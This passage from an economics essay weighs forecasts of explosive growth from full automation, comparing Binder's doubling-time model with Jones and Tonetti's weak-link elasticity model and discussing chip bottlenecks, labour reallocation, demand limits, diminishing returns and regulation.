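Input-output tables record dollars, so they can hide a shortage of one part within a large industry. For example, a table that groups all gears together does not distinguish the scarce reducers in humanoid robots from conveyor gearboxes. The equipment data are even less detailed, covering only about 70 broad industries, so each of Binder's 398 industries gets the average for its group. A shortage that the tables miss would usually delay growth without lowering its long-run rate, because manufacturers can expand the supply of a scarce part once it becomes valuable. This seems true of reducers.

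When Binder published the series, one reader argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of the expansion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build chip plants well in advance. If a plant took three years to build and the economy grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, the plant would have to be sized for an economy almost six times as large as the one that started building it (e^(0.59 × 3) ≈ 5.9). The reader doubted that money alone could speed up something so complex, and Binder admitted not having studied the question in detail.

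The delay at TSMC's first Arizona plant supports the reader's view, since money did not bring in skilled workers soon enough. Full automation would remove that shortage, but production of lithography machines would still have to double every year. So chips could plausibly make the first few doublings much slower than in Binder's model, unless the robots could run on simpler chips.

### The last few tasks

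Many economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". In their model, production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like the parts of a car, and one or higher when no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3.

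Suppose that machines do unlimited amounts of the work that now accounts for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Automating everything that people now do at a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. Automating 95% of all tasks would raise it about 3.6 times.

Binder reaches a very different number from the same 5%. He argues in AI Frontiers that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers replaced by machines could move to the remaining tasks. Both calculations are right, but Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves the remaining tasks with the workers they have now. If the other workers joined them, each of those tasks would get 20 times as much labour and the gain would be 20 times as large, about 72-fold.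 Binder's figure is lower only because he assumes fixed proportions (*σ* = 0).

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can change jobs quickly enough. An accountant cannot become an electrician in a month, though an AI that watched through a camera and gave instructions might make the switch much easier, as in Forethought's first stage. The remaining tasks may also be in places where few of the spare workers live.

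A 20-fold expansion is a little over four doublings, which would take about five years at Binder's slower rate. Binder expects people and AI to have automated the last tasks by then. If some tasks still needed people, growth would slow to the pace at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

They also simulated how long automation would take. If automation continues as in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. In this second case, income becomes infinite just before 2060 if no task needs a person. Infinite income suggests that the model leaves out some limit, such as land or energy, but growth in the model still takes off only once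 the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will not speed up much until machines do the vast majority of weak-link tasks.

The simulations depend on how fast automation went in the past, which nobody has recorded. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call this a "heroic measurement". They infer from it that machines in American business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum would be 0.1 points.

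The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes care, teaching and sport, while Binder counts physical output. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, but two of these, nursing a confused patient through the night and running a kindergarten, would limit income without limiting the production of steel or robots. A third, rewiring an old building, is closer to industrial work and resembles the repairs that no robot has yet done in the car plant trials.

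In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts the idea of weak links but expects robots to match people at general labour around 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and the value of *σ* would no longer matter much. The argument holds if the date is right, but economic theory cannot predict when robots will reach that level.

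### Demand, diminishing returns and regulation

An economy that doubles every year needs demand for its output. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that production has to end in consumption. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, they would end up with the equivalent of empty cities. People also have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy.

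This is a good reason to expect the growth to end, but not soon. According to an estimate in AI Frontiers, bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Governments might also want factories for weapons, for which demand has no natural limit. If economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would produce four times as much, and fear of falling behind could keep investment high even if consumers had enough.

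The essay's second objection is that models in which growth never slows assume that doubling the equipment doubles the output. If output instead rises in proportion to *K*^*α*, where *K* is the amount of equipment and *α* is even slightly below one, the growth rate eventually falls toward zero. The decline can be slow. The growth rate is proportional to *K*^(*α* − 1), so with *α* = 0.9 equipment must grow a thousandfold to halve the rate (1,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5). Binder's model also has no diminishing returns except those he adds for mining and energy. Whether that is reasonable depends on how scarce land, ores and fuel become, since robots can make everything else.

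Critics of explosive growth also often point out that new ideas are getting harder to find. That objection bears on the argument that if automated workers also do research, a larger economy produces better technology and so grows faster still. Epoch AI reviews this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI* and calls the evidence for it "strong but not unfaltering". Binder's doubling times don't depend on it, because they need no new ideas beyond those that automate the work.

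Governments could refuse to allow any of this. According to the article in AI Frontiers, rules in one place would move the factories elsewhere, and the profits would tempt some country to accept them. But this underestimates how much a newcomer would have to import at the start. A permissive country without its own mines, magnet plants and chip industry would depend on suppliers who could stop selling, as China did with magnets in 2025. A few large economies acting together could delay an automated industry for years by withholding these supplies, but they would find it much harder to stop one that had grown large enough to make its own chips and magnets.
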